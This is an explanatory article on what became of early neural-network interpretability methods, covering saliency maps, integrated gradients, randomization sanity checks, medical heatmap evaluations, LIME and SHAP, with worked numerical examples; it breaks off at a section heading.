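# What became of saliency maps, TCAV, network dissection and other early interpretability methods

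## What the older methods set out to explain

A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. Its designers choose the training method, but they don't decide what the network learns, which is stored as a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. Between about 2013 and 2022, they introduced several methods that became well known. Saliency maps colour in the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's output. Network dissection attaches labels such as "lamp" to single neurons. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a classifier is to a human concept such as stripes. Causal tracing searches for the place inside a language model where a given fact is stored.

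Researchers have since turned to large language models and newer tools, many of them called "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that the researcher Chris Olah coined this term in contrast to saliency methods. The older methods have had different fates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the newer field, covers saliency maps and their relatives only briefly but describes them as widely used for explanation and debugging.

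### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose an image has just two pixels, left and right, and a network gives it a score. The pixel values form the input layer. Behind it sits a hidden layer of two neurons, where a neuron is simply one number that the network computes. Each neuron multiplies every pixel value by a fixed number (its weight for that pixel), adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. The output layer then combines the two neurons, with weights of its own:

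- edge neuron = max(0, left − right)
- brightness neuron = max(0, left + right)
- score = 2 × edge neuron + 1 × brightness neuron

If the left pixel is 2 and the right pixel is 1, the edge neuron's activation for this image is 1, the brightness neuron's is 3, and the score is 5. Swapping the pixels lowers the edge neuron's activation to 0 and leaves the brightness neuron's at 3, so the score falls to 3. Activations change with every image, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

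A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. In the original image, raising the left pixel by 0.1 raises both neurons by 0.1 and the score by 0.3, so the gradient of the score with respect to the left pixel is 3. Raising the right pixel by 0.1 lowers the edge neuron, raises the brightness neuron and lowers the score by 0.1, so its gradient is −1. A simple saliency map would therefore colour the left pixel three times as strongly as the right. In the swapped image, the edge neuron stays at zero under small changes, so both gradients are 1 and both pixels get the same colour. The gradients differ between the two images even though the weights are the same, so a gradient explains one input at a time and not the network as a whole. Training also uses gradients, to work out how the error depends on each weight and adjust the weights to reduce it. Interpretability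 researchers reuse the same calculation with the weights fixed.

Real networks differ mainly in size and wiring. A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, applies small sets of weights at every position of the image. Each set produces a grid of activations called a channel, which usually counts as one neuron. A transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Its attention modules move information between tokens, while its MLP layers process each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In a transformer, "neuron" normally means one hidden value inside an MLP layer.

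### Neurons and directions

The two activations of the small network, 1 and 3, also give the coordinates of a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. Reading a single neuron means measuring along its axis. One can also measure along any other direction by multiplying each activation by a chosen number and adding the products. Along the direction (1, 1), the reading is 1 + 3 = 4, which is twice the value of the left pixel. This relationship holds for every image whose left side is at least as bright as its right, although neither neuron alone gives the left pixel's value.

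Researchers have long disagreed about whether to study neurons or directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared individual neurons in the upper layers of networks with random mixtures of neurons and found no difference in how meaningful they looked. They suggested that the activation space as a whole carries the meaning. But *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reported that in image models, single neurons matched human concepts better than the axes of a randomly rotated layer did.

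Whether individual neurons can be interpreted depends partly on the architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the axes in some layers are arbitrary. One could scramble a set of word vectors with a linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with completely different axes. It makes no sense to interpret single axes in such a layer, but directions can still be meaningful. In a well-known result, the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands at "queen". A step such as ReLU acts on each axis separately, which encourages the network's representations to line up with individual neurons. Convolutional layers and the hidden values of MLP layers have such a "privileged basis", but the residual stream does not. Even with a privileged basis, this alignment is not guaranteed.

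Neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, and are then called polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives an early example from an image model, where the search for the picture that most activated one neuron produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, regardless of how the search began. An accurate label for such a neuron has to list several things.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or the colour red. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. If the three directions are at equal angles, a pure red reads as 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU then sets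 the negative readings to zero. No information is lost as long as colours rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, but with some interference, so that a feature that was fully on also produced a faint reading, about 0.31, for each of its two neighbours. These results show that superposition happens in small networks with artificial data. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

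If features do overlap in this way, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate them. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the model under study as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a version that takes an activation vector a, computes a longer list of feature values f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), and reconstructs the original as â = W₂f + b₂. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total amount of feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. SAEs are newer than most of the methods discussed here, but researchers now compare the older methods with SAEs most often.

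### Four questions about a network

To judge what became of each interpretability method, it is more useful to ask what researchers wanted to learn from it than to rank the methods from shallow to deep. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare explaining individual outputs to behaviourist psychology, and studying internal representations to the cognitive science that followed, but they add that the two kinds of work complement each other.

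| What the researcher wants to know | Older methods | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input mattered? | Saliency maps, LIME, SHAP, attention maps | A score for each pixel, word or other input feature |
| What does a neuron respond to? | Feature visualization, network dissection | A picture or a label for the neuron |
| Does the model use a given human concept? | TCAV | A sensitivity score for the concept |
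| Where does the model hold a fact? | Causal tracing | A map of effects across layers and tokens |

The methods in the top row all produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. Saliency maps usually rely on gradients, LIME and SHAP alter the input and measure how the output changes, and attention maps show the weights a transformer uses to mix information from different tokens. None of them describes the computation between input and output. A heatmap that highlights a zebra's flank doesn't show whether the classifier detected the stripes, the outline or the grass between the legs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general complaint that such methods reveal sensitivity, not mechanism. That is true, but it is a complaint about scope, since a method can measure sensitivity well without explaining the mechanism.

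Feature visualization generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, and network dissection compares a neuron's activations with the objects, parts and colours that people have marked in images. Both methods study individual neurons, so how well they work depends on how many neurons are polysemantic.

TCAV instead works with a direction in a network's activation space. It starts from something close to a linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. TCAV was an early attempt to test whether the network uses such information.

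Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the usual procedure as three runs: one on a clean input, one on a corrupted input, and one on the corrupted input with some clean activations restored. In the two-pixel network, the original image scores 5 and the swapped image scores 3. If we run the swapped image again but overwrite the edge neuron's 0 with the 1 from the original run, the score returns to 5. Overwriting the brightness neuron changes nothing, since it holds 3 in both runs. The edge neuron therefore accounts for the whole difference in score between these two images, although the brightness neuron contributes 3 points to each score.

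Image classifiers were the main object of study for most of this period. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count of papers at the 2020 edition of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in which over three times as many referred to the main computer-vision conference as to any of the main language-processing conferences. Language researchers were using probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons from about 2016, but when people in machine learning spoke of interpretability they mostly meant heatmaps over pictures. Causal tracing, from 2022, is the latest of the cases and the only one in the table designed for large language models from the start. This focus on images affects how the evidence can be used, because many of the experiments that damaged or supported the older methods used convolutional image models, and it is an open question how far findings carry over from one kind of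 network to another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes the same uncertainty about the newer research.

### Looking right and being right

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to people. It can easily be one without the other. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful, even though it looks absurd. Highlighting the animal's face would look more plausible but misdescribe the model. When an explanation looks strange, people can't tell by eye whether the explanation is wrong or the model works in a strange way.

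For years, much of the field judged explanations by eye. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. They found that 33% offered only hand-picked examples as evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with human subjects. Even the quantitative evaluations often measured plausibility, meaning how well the explanations matched human expectations.

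A randomization test is one of the easier ways to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Researchers scramble the model's weights, or retrain it on random labels, and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model had learned. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since an explanation may change with the weights and still be wrong.

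### Four possible fates

Each of the older methods, or some part of it, has met one or more of the following fates.

- It is still in use under its own name, for roughly its original purpose.
- Later work has absorbed it under another name. The calculation or the central idea survives, whether or not the people who use it know where it came from.
- Researchers keep it as a baseline or a test. They no longer turn to it for explanations, but they measure newer methods against it or apply a check that someone first devised for it.
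- Researchers have dropped it.

A single method can have several of these fates at once, because most methods combine a calculation, a claim about what the result means and a way of checking that claim, and what happens to one part need not happen to the others.

A method can fall out of fashion without being shown wrong, and how unfashionable it seems depends on where one looks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for publications from 2024 and found 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence", the label usually applied to LIME and SHAP, and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability". The search undercounts the newer field, much of which appears on blogs or under other names, but the size of the gap suggests that the older tradition is still active. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language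 models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who follows one may never encounter the earlier methods or any refutation of them.

Showing that a method is wrong requires an experiment in which a specific claim made for it fails. Some methods have failed such experiments and stayed popular, while others faded because the models changed. A tool that explains why a classifier chose one label out of a thousand is less useful when the output is a page of text. A method can also remain useful after one claim about it fails. A heatmap may poorly explain how a network reached its answer but still help an engineer notice that the training photographs of wolves all have snow in them.

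## Saliency maps and the tests that some of them failed

In the two-pixel network, the gradient was 3 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. A real image classifier has a gradient for each of many thousands of pixels, and a heatmap of them often looks like noise. Researchers therefore proposed a series of methods that turn the same gradients into cleaner pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that two of these methods produced maps that hardly depended on the network. The plain gradient map passed the paper's tests, so the common summary that "saliency maps failed" is too broad.

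### From a gradient to a heatmap

Let S(x) be a classifier's score for one class, such as "dog", on an image x. The plain gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Researchers often drop the minus signs before they draw the map, a habit that later caused confusion.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel:

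E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. For the two-pixel image with values 2 and 1, this gives 6 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. The two numbers add up to the score of 5, so one can read them as shares of it. The sum is exact here because the small network contains only weights and ReLUs, and it generally fails in networks that also add constants. A pixel with the value 0, which usually means black, always gets a score of zero, even if its blackness matters to the classifier.

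Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. To compute a gradient, software starts at the score and sends a signal back through the layers, and the signal stops at any neuron whose ReLU is off. Guided backpropagation also stops it wherever it is negative. If a neuron with activation f receives the signal R, it passes back

R if f > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the edge neuron's weight in the output layer were −2 instead of 2. The ordinary gradients for the same image would be −1 and 3. Guided backpropagation would ignore the edge neuron and give 1 and 1, as it would if the weight were −20. The method produces crisp, attractive pictures but discards some of the information in the weights.

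Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each channel k of that layer is a grid of activations, Aᵏ. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the score over the Z positions of the grid to find how much the channel as a whole matters, and then adds up the channels in proportion:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

E(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The grid is much coarser than the image, often only 7 by 7, so the enlarged map is a soft blob over part of the picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this blob by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. Grad-CAM was an early use of gradients on a network's internal parts, a technique researchers now also apply to language models.

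SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image N times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them:

E(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂S(x + gᵢ)/∂x

where each gᵢ is a fresh sample of noise. In the two-pixel network, the gradients are 3 and −1 whenever the left pixel is brighter, and 1 and 1 when the right one is. If mild noise reverses the order in one copy out of ten, SmoothGrad gives 2.8 and −0.8. In a deep network, where gradients can change sharply between almost identical images, averaging removes much of the speckle.

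### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients miss a feature's contribution when the network's response to it has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. If x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and the whole increase is due to x because nothing else changed. At x = 2, however, the gradient is 0, so the saliency map assigns x no importance. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, since 2 × 0 is 0. The same thing happens in a classifier when stripes have already raised the score for "zebra" as high as they can.

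Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x̄ that stands for the absence of information, typically a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradients it meets on the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

For min(x, 1) with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Integrated gradients multiply the average gradient, ½, by the change in x, 2, to give x a score of 1. Software approximates the integral by computing gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path.

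The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from such properties, or axioms, because none of the experiments they considered could separate an explanation's errors from the model's. One axiom, for example, requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. They argued that integrated gradients were uniquely suited to the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) recounts that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, though the method is unique under other sets of axioms.

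Axioms don't determine which baseline to use. In the two-pixel network with a black baseline, integrated gradients give the original image scores of 6 and −1, the same as gradient times input. If the baseline is instead the swapped image, with values 1 and 2, the scores are 2 and 0. Both results are correct. The first explains why the network's output is 5 rather than 0, and the second why it is 5 rather than 3. A user who sees only the heatmap can't tell which difference it explains. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review proofs that no attribution method has every desirable property. They conclude that every method depends on choices like the baseline, and they want researchers to report those choices alongside the map.

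### What happened when the weights were random

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a model unless it depends on what the model has learned. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input. After each stage, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing images). In further runs, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

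They measured similarity with Spearman correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, both with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern, and HOG, which compares the directions of local edges. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all these measures.

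To test whether the maps depended on the training data, the team also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones.

| Method | Result in Adebayo and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Changed substantially when the labels were random |
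| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the pictures still looked similar |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the team randomized. For an X-ray of a child's hand, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a network trained to estimate the child's age and a network with entirely random weights. When the network was trained on random labels, the guided backpropagation map changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, so a person looking at it would have had little reason to doubt it.

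Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those from guided backpropagation, so its pass depends on the other comparisons.

Integrated gradients gave the most confusing result. The bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the Spearman correlation stayed high when computed without signs, but with signs it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The network's weights determined whether each pixel counted for or against the class, which a map without signs hides. The bird's shape survived because the formula multiplies gradients by the image itself.

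Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of the work, a workshop paper called *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That paper reported near-perfect correlations between the integrated gradients of trained and random digit classifiers. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives those pixels a score of exactly zero for any network, so two maps automatically agree on most of the image. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero. When they dropped the signs but counted only the non-black pixels, it was about 0.4, the same as for pairs of maps with purely random gradients. They added that this didn't prove the method trustworthy.

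Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no classifier and no training, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A one-layer network helps explain the resemblance. It slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at any pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. Across a patch of plain sky, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient, but at the outline of a bird the pattern changes and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore produces a picture of edges. People who recognize the object in the outline may assume that the classifier recognized it too.

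### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a map can stay unchanged because of the choice of images rather than an insensitive method. A good map for a classifier trained on MNIST should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond to the digit because it is the only object in the picture. The two maps would then match even if the method depended fully on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld suspected a similar problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

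So they designed tasks in which the relevant part of the image was not simply the part that stood out. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso alone. On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, just as the plain gradient did. In the tasks with several objects, it highlighted the one that determined the label.

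Their evidence is a set of example maps, but it's enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It gives less support for using the method in practice, because on ordinary photographs the map still barely changed as the classifier's weights were randomized. An engineer debugging such a classifier has the same problem whether the fault lies with the method or with the combination of method and task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accordingly treats a failed check as a fact about that combination.

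Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized the measurements instead. They started from a contradiction between randomization tests and occlusion tests, in which researchers blur the regions that a map marks as most important and measure how far the classifier's score falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients under occlusion, but worse under randomization. LRP, which several members of the team had helped to invent, divides the score among neurons one layer at a time.

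Noise is part of the explanation. SSIM is low between two maps of pure noise because they have nothing in common, so a method can get an excellent score by being noisy, whether or not its noise has anything to do with the model. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to be noisy, which gives the plain gradient map an unfair advantage.

Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. In the two-pixel network, the edge neuron's activation is 1 and the brightness neuron's is 3. If we replace both output weights with random draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the brightness neuron will still have the larger effect on the score about 80% of the time, because its activation is three times as large. A faithful map of the half-random network should therefore somewhat resemble the original. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a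 layer unchanged, keep even more of their behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained highly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is also flawed, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data. But their argument about randomization doesn't depend on occlusion being perfect. They recommend using randomization only to test whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods whose maps do.

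Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, so that noisy methods lose their advantage. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version avoids comparing maps altogether. It measures the complexity of a map by its entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over many values, and calculates

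(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

where ξ_random comes from the same network with all its weights randomized. If the map reflects the model, it should become more disordered when the model does.

The second version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. No method was consistently best across networks and datasets, and some occasionally ranked below a map of random numbers. Every method's maps changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all ten methods passed by Binder and colleagues' yes-or-no standard. The new tests aren't fully reliable either. The two versions and the original all scored between about 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means a test reacts correctly to both small and disruptive changes.

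None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model, or that people can't verify this just by looking at it. The evidence no longer supports a general ranking of methods, or the advice to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation because plain gradients changed more in the tests. The original warning about guided backpropagation still applies to ordinary photographs and standard classifiers, at least until the user has checked the method on the model they are using. The lesson for integrated gradients is to keep the positive and negative signs of the attributions.

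Researchers still run the test, and the results still depend on how they measure similarity. For example, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical image classifier with a built-in heatmap. After its developers randomized all of the weights, the most highlighted tenth of the image overlapped with the original by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps was 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, so the overlap is more informative here. Of two other recent papers on attribution, *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, while *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports SSIM but treats the test as one diagnostic among others. Researchers have also applied the idea to sparse autoencoders.

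### Heatmaps in medicine

A doctor might want a heatmap to find the disease in an image, or to check that the classifier relied on the disease and not on something irrelevant, such as a marker at the edge of the X-ray. Most medical evaluations test how well heatmaps locate the disease, because radiologists can outline it for comparison, and no such reference exists for what the classifier used.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on three network architectures and ten conditions. The researchers measured how well the heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines of each condition. They used intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover, and a more lenient hit rate that doesn't require a map to find a condition's full extent. Grad-CAM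 was generally the most accurate, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Grad-CAM was also more accurate when the classifier was more confident.

A poor match may come from the classifier rather than the map, as with the snow behind the huskies. In that case, the heatmap has revealed that irrelevant spots influenced the model, which Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes as its purpose. For locating the disease itself, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) instead recommends training a model specifically to detect or outline the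 abnormality.

Evidence about faithfulness is more worrying. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues made subtle changes to chest X-rays and checked how the diagnosis and the heatmap responded. The changes reduced a commercial prototype's AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones, by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map. The map would therefore not have warned a radiologist that the diagnosis had become less reliable. Experts asked to spot the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) tested such maps on X-rays of the arm and shoulder and also concluded that they are not trustworthy.

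Some recent results are much more favourable. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, from February 2026, reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of lung tumours on 912 CT images. The few lesions that the maps missed were mostly faint or under 3 mm across. When three radiologists read the scans with the heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. However, they read each scan without the heatmap first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the scan a second time. The heatmaps also show what the classifier found, so we can't tell whether the explanation helped the radiologists or they just benefited from a second opinion.

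### Who still uses them

Saliency maps remain common wherever people use neural networks to classify images. Sarpong and Commey call feature attribution, the wider family that includes LIME and SHAP, one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. In medical research, Grad-CAM is the usual choice. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a chest X-ray paper from August 2026, says Grad-CAM is popular because it is simple and practical. Researchers can add it to many trained convolutional networks with little effort and no retraining.

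Recent papers tend to make modest claims for Grad-CAM. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma*, from April 2026, uses it as a rough aid for analysing errors on images of oral tissue and warns readers not to treat the highlighted regions as tumour boundaries. *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier from May 2026, comes with a similar warning. Clinicians reviewed 100 of its heatmaps and found at least a partial match with the expected abnormality in 95% of them, and signs that image artifacts had influenced the classifier in 9%. All 100 came from images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the review can't show how useful the maps are when the classifier is wrong. The review also measured how plausible the maps looked to clinicians, not how faithfully they reflected what the classifier had used.

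The difference between the two also matters in practice outside medicine. *FedXCrop* (2026), a system for detecting crop diseases, draws maps with both Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's maps pointed to the diseased spots more often. But when the developers randomized the classifier's final layer, the SmoothGrad maps kept a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, while Grad-CAM's fell to 0.39. When they also randomized the last block of the network, SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.81, and it dropped to about 0.3 only when they randomized deeper layers. Binder and colleagues showed that some similarity is to be expected, but the developers concluded that much of the SmoothGrad map came from the structure of the image rather than from what the classifier had learned about disease. They therefore advise readers to give less weight to SmoothGrad's greater success at locating diseased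 spots.

Whether saliency maps help people depends on the task. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments on the maps, found benefits in some studies, no effect in others and harm in a few. When participants had to predict whether a model would be right, the maps helped in two studies but not in two others. In another study, they helped only when the model was wrong. The evidence was more encouraging for detecting bias, and professional developers reported that the maps helped them check whether a model would generalize to new data.

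## LIME and SHAP, which explain by changing the input

A gradient-based saliency map requires access to a network's weights. It also can't explain many of the models that score loan applications, because these are collections of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. LIME and SHAP avoid both problems because they only need to change the input and observe the output.

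Suppose a lender's model considers only whether an applicant's income is high and whether their repayment record is clean. It gives these scores:

| | Poor record | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10 | 40 |
| High income | 30 | 80 |

A high income adds 20 points if the record is poor and 40 if it is clean. The two features interact, so there is no single correct answer to how many of the best applicant's 80 points come from income. LIME and SHAP use different rules to assign a number.

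### Fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting random words from a document or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model f on each copy z and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the results. The fit minimises

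Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and Ω limits how many features g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The applicant with 80 points has only four possible inputs. If LIME weights them equally, it gives income 30 points and the record 40. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach 40 and 50, which are the points the applicant would lose if one feature changed and the other stayed the same. The user has to choose the neighbourhood, and each set of scores is correct for its own neighbourhood. With larger inputs, LIME must sample copies at random, so two runs can also give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

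LIME can still expose a bad model whose accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But LIME can only show the effect of features it varies. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches won't reveal that the colour matters.

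### Dividing the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Starting from an applicant with a low income and a poor record, there are two orders:

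- Income first: income adds 20 points (10 to 30), then the record adds 50 (30 to 80).
- Record first: the record adds 30 points (10 to 40), then income adds 40 (40 to 80).

The Shapley value of income is therefore (20 + 40)/2 = 30, and that of the record is (50 + 30)/2 = 40. Together they add up to the 70-point difference between the two applicants. Each value includes half of the extra 20 points that come from having both advantages.

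For a set F of features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's output when it knows only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that simply add up a score for each feature, only this one has three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so software usually estimates the values. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME with the weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

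As with integrated gradients, the user has to choose a baseline. SHAP usually uses the average prediction rather than the prediction for one reference applicant. If half of all applicants have a high income and half have a clean record, and the two are independent, the average score is 40. For the same applicant and model, income then gets 17.5 points and the record gets 22.5.

Correlated features cause more trouble. Suppose half of applicants have both a high income and a clean record, and the rest have neither. A second model ignores the record and gives 80 points for a high income and 10 for a low one. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected output given the known features, so learning that the record is clean raises the expected score from 45 to 80, because it reveals a high income. The record gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it. A common shortcut treats the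 features as independent, which correctly gives the record no credit. But this requires running the model on applicants with high incomes and poor records, who don't exist in the data.

### Classifiers built to look innocent

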